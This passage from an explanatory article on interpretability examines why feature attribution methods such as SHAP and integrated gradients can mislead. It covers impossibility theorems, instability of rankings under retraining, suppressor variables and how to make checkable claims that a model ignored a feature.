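Agreement between methods doesn't establish that a score is right either, because related methods can share an error. In the heart study, GradientSHAP (another name for Grad-SHAP) and a smoothed version of integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.96, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than either alone. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods, which weakens one of Jain and Wallace's original arguments. They suggest checking explanations against human intuition instead, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, that measures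 plausibility.

In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, people compared conflicting explanations and described how they decide between them. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Even if everyone agreed on one method and computed it exactly, its scores might not answer the question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

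- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if there are many baselines).
- **Linearity.** If a model is a sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score then depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Take two models with a single input:

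f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Since there is only one feature, completeness forces its score to be 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1, while the slope of g is 3 − 4(1) = −1, so increasing x slightly would raise f and lower g.

Integrated gradients scores g by averaging slopes that fall steadily from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input. The average is 1, which doesn't show where the slope changed sign. If x were something a loan applicant could change and the output were the chance of approval, the same score could go with advice to raise x or to lower it, depending on the slope at the input.

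The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the set of possible models includes functions that bend in different places, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Second, the baseline isn't confined to the immediate surroundings of the input. Otherwise, two models could not behave differently near the input and still make up the difference on the way to the baseline.

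"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose someone has a rule for deciding, from the scores alone, whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Let the sensitivity of the rule be its lowest chance of saying "yes" for any model where the right answer is yes, and its specificity the lowest chance of saying "no" for any model where the right answer is no. (This is the statistical sense of "sensitivity", not the slope.) Then

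sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

This is because the two models above have the same score, so the rule must return "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, which is no better than guessing "yes" with probability p without using the scores.

This result is about the worst case. It doesn't mean that integrated gradients or SHAP are useless on average, and a rule could do well if the models people train rarely bend like g. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, where these methods often did little better than guessing. They also apply the argument to two other common tasks, finding features that a model relies on for bad reasons and advising people how to change a decision.

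The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It is right by definition for very small changes, but it can be badly wrong about larger ones, as with saturation.

Bilodeau and colleagues' constructive reply is to state exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. For the question about a small increase, one extra run of each model is enough here:

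| | x = 1 | x = 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| g | 1 | 0.88 | −0.12 |

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" reports that simply running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can beat many more complex attribution methods. The model could still behave differently between the tested points, and testing combinations of many features takes a lot of runs. But this approach directly tests the behaviour in question, and more runs improve the answer, while more steps of integrated gradients would only compute the attribution score of 1 more exactly.

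### Correlated features and retraining

Another theorem concerns rankings of the features that matter most to a model overall, not for one output. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful.** If a model's scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
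- **Stable.** The ranking is the same however often the model is retrained.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the previous theorem.)

A feature ranking can't always be complete, stable and faithful to the model. Suppose features j and k carry much the same information, and training can produce one model that scores j higher and another that scores k higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j also comes first for the second model. But that model scores k higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. Putting k first would make the ranking unfaithful to the first model.

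Caraker and colleagues checked their proof in Lean, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption. The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order of two features, and whether this holds depends on the data. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 swapped only 2% of the time, because one clearly mattered more. In a set of consumer loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable. The problem arises only when features are both correlated and similarly important.

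Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public tabular datasets to see how common this is. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, a program that builds models from many small decision trees, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models. By this test, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

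One unstable pair of features is enough for a dataset to count towards the 68%, even if neither feature matters much, and datasets with more features have more pairs. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs. But chance can also inflate it, since a pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models in the long run still has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold, and a large dataset has hundreds of pairs. The survey is good evidence that the problem is common, but not that most rankings are unstable near the top.

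### Why instability is not an error about one model

Suppose one model has learned to use only sentence A of the three-sentence example, and another only sentence B. Both give the right answer when the text contains both sentences. Faithful scores would give all the credit to A in the first model and to B in the second. This difference in scores reflects a real difference between the models, which removing A would confirm by changing only the first model's answer. Caraker and colleagues likewise say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model.

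They also separated variation between networks from variation in the KernelSHAP calculation, which samples at random. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs had an unstable order when they retrained a small neural network 20 times, compared with 11% when they kept one network and repeated only the calculation. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks.

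*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different kinds of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models differed in at least one of their three most important features. An audit might find that sex was among the top three in one model but not in the other, and both findings could be correct.

Consistency across retrained models does not prove that attribution maps are faithful. In the study by Arends and colleagues, SmoothGrad's maps were the most consistent, with an average correlation of 0.82. But it was also one of three methods whose maps still resembled the originals after the network's parameters were completely randomised, so some of its consistency may come from the recordings rather than from anything the networks learned.

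### What averaging costs

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, called DASH, is to train many models, average their SHAP importances, and report a tie when two features can't be told apart. This gives up completeness to gain stability. They recommend at least 25 models, though some pairs need more. To get the order of two features wrong no more than 5% of the time, the number of models M has to satisfy

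M ≥ 2.71·σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' importances and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. For the two tumour measurements, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120.

In their experiment, the order of this pair still reversed 29.8% of the time with averages of 25 models, and never with averages of 50. The second result is probably weaker than it looks, because they had trained only 50 models in total. If they drew each group without repeats, every group of 50 contained the same models, so the order could not reverse.

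Almost no one has the computing power to train 25 large language models to explain one of them. Averaging scores across models also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while a person affected by a decision usually wants to know about the model that made it. In a simulation of loan applications, 43.2% of the rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason, but that reason is wrong if the lender's actual model rejected someone because of their salary and the averaged reason is their bonus. Caraker and colleagues recommend single-model scores, with a warning about instability, for debugging a model in use. The same should apply to explaining its individual decisions.

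### Important to the model, unrelated to the outcome

A high attribution score does not establish that a feature is related to what the model predicts, although people often read it that way. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that this reading can be wrong even for the best possible model. In one of their examples, age and a disease both affect blood pressure, but age has no connection with the disease. A good model for predicting the disease uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, which improves predictions without being informative on its own.

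Suppose that a patient's blood pressure is 30 points above a reference value, 20 because of age and 10 because of the disease. The model subtracts the effect of age:

output = 30 − 20 = 10

If someone changes only the recorded age, so that the model subtracts 40, the output falls to −10. But a real patient with the same disease whose age adds 40 points would also have a higher reading. That patient's output would be 50 − 40 = 10, so the output doesn't vary with age among real patients.

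The model uses age in the sense that changing the recorded age changes the output, so a method that measures influence correctly gives age a high score. But the score doesn't show that the model treats older patients as more likely to be ill, or that age has anything to do with the disease. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give scores to suppressors. They conclude that researchers should define what an explanation is supposed to establish before designing a method, which is similar to Bilodeau and colleagues' advice.

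### When "the model ignored this feature" is justified

A score of zero is weak evidence that a model ignored something. For the model

h(x) = x − x²

any complete method gives x a score of 0 at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, because the output is 0 at both points. Yet the slope at x = 1 is −1, and at x = 0.5 the output is 0.25. Zero scores from leave-one-out can come from redundancy, and zero gradients from saturation. It is also possible to build models whose maps mislead, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, so a reassuring map from a developer deserves some caution.

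Someone who compared real patients of different ages in the blood pressure model would find no difference in the output and might report that the model ignored age, although the model depends on age for every patient. A claim that a model ignored an input is incomplete without a statement of what else was allowed to change.

A checkable claim would state what the testers changed, what they kept fixed and which output they measured. For example, they might report that changing only the stated age, from 30 to 60, did not alter a hiring model's decision in any of 1,000 randomly chosen applications. This change would then probably alter the decision in fewer than 0.3% of similar applications (with 95% confidence). The result wouldn't cover other ages, the scores behind the model's decisions, or a retrained version of the model.

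If changing only the stated age changes the decision on even one application, the claim that the model always ignores age is false, but no number of unchanged decisions can fully prove that claim. Leaving age out of the input guarantees that the stated age has no influence, though the model may still be able to infer age from a graduation date.
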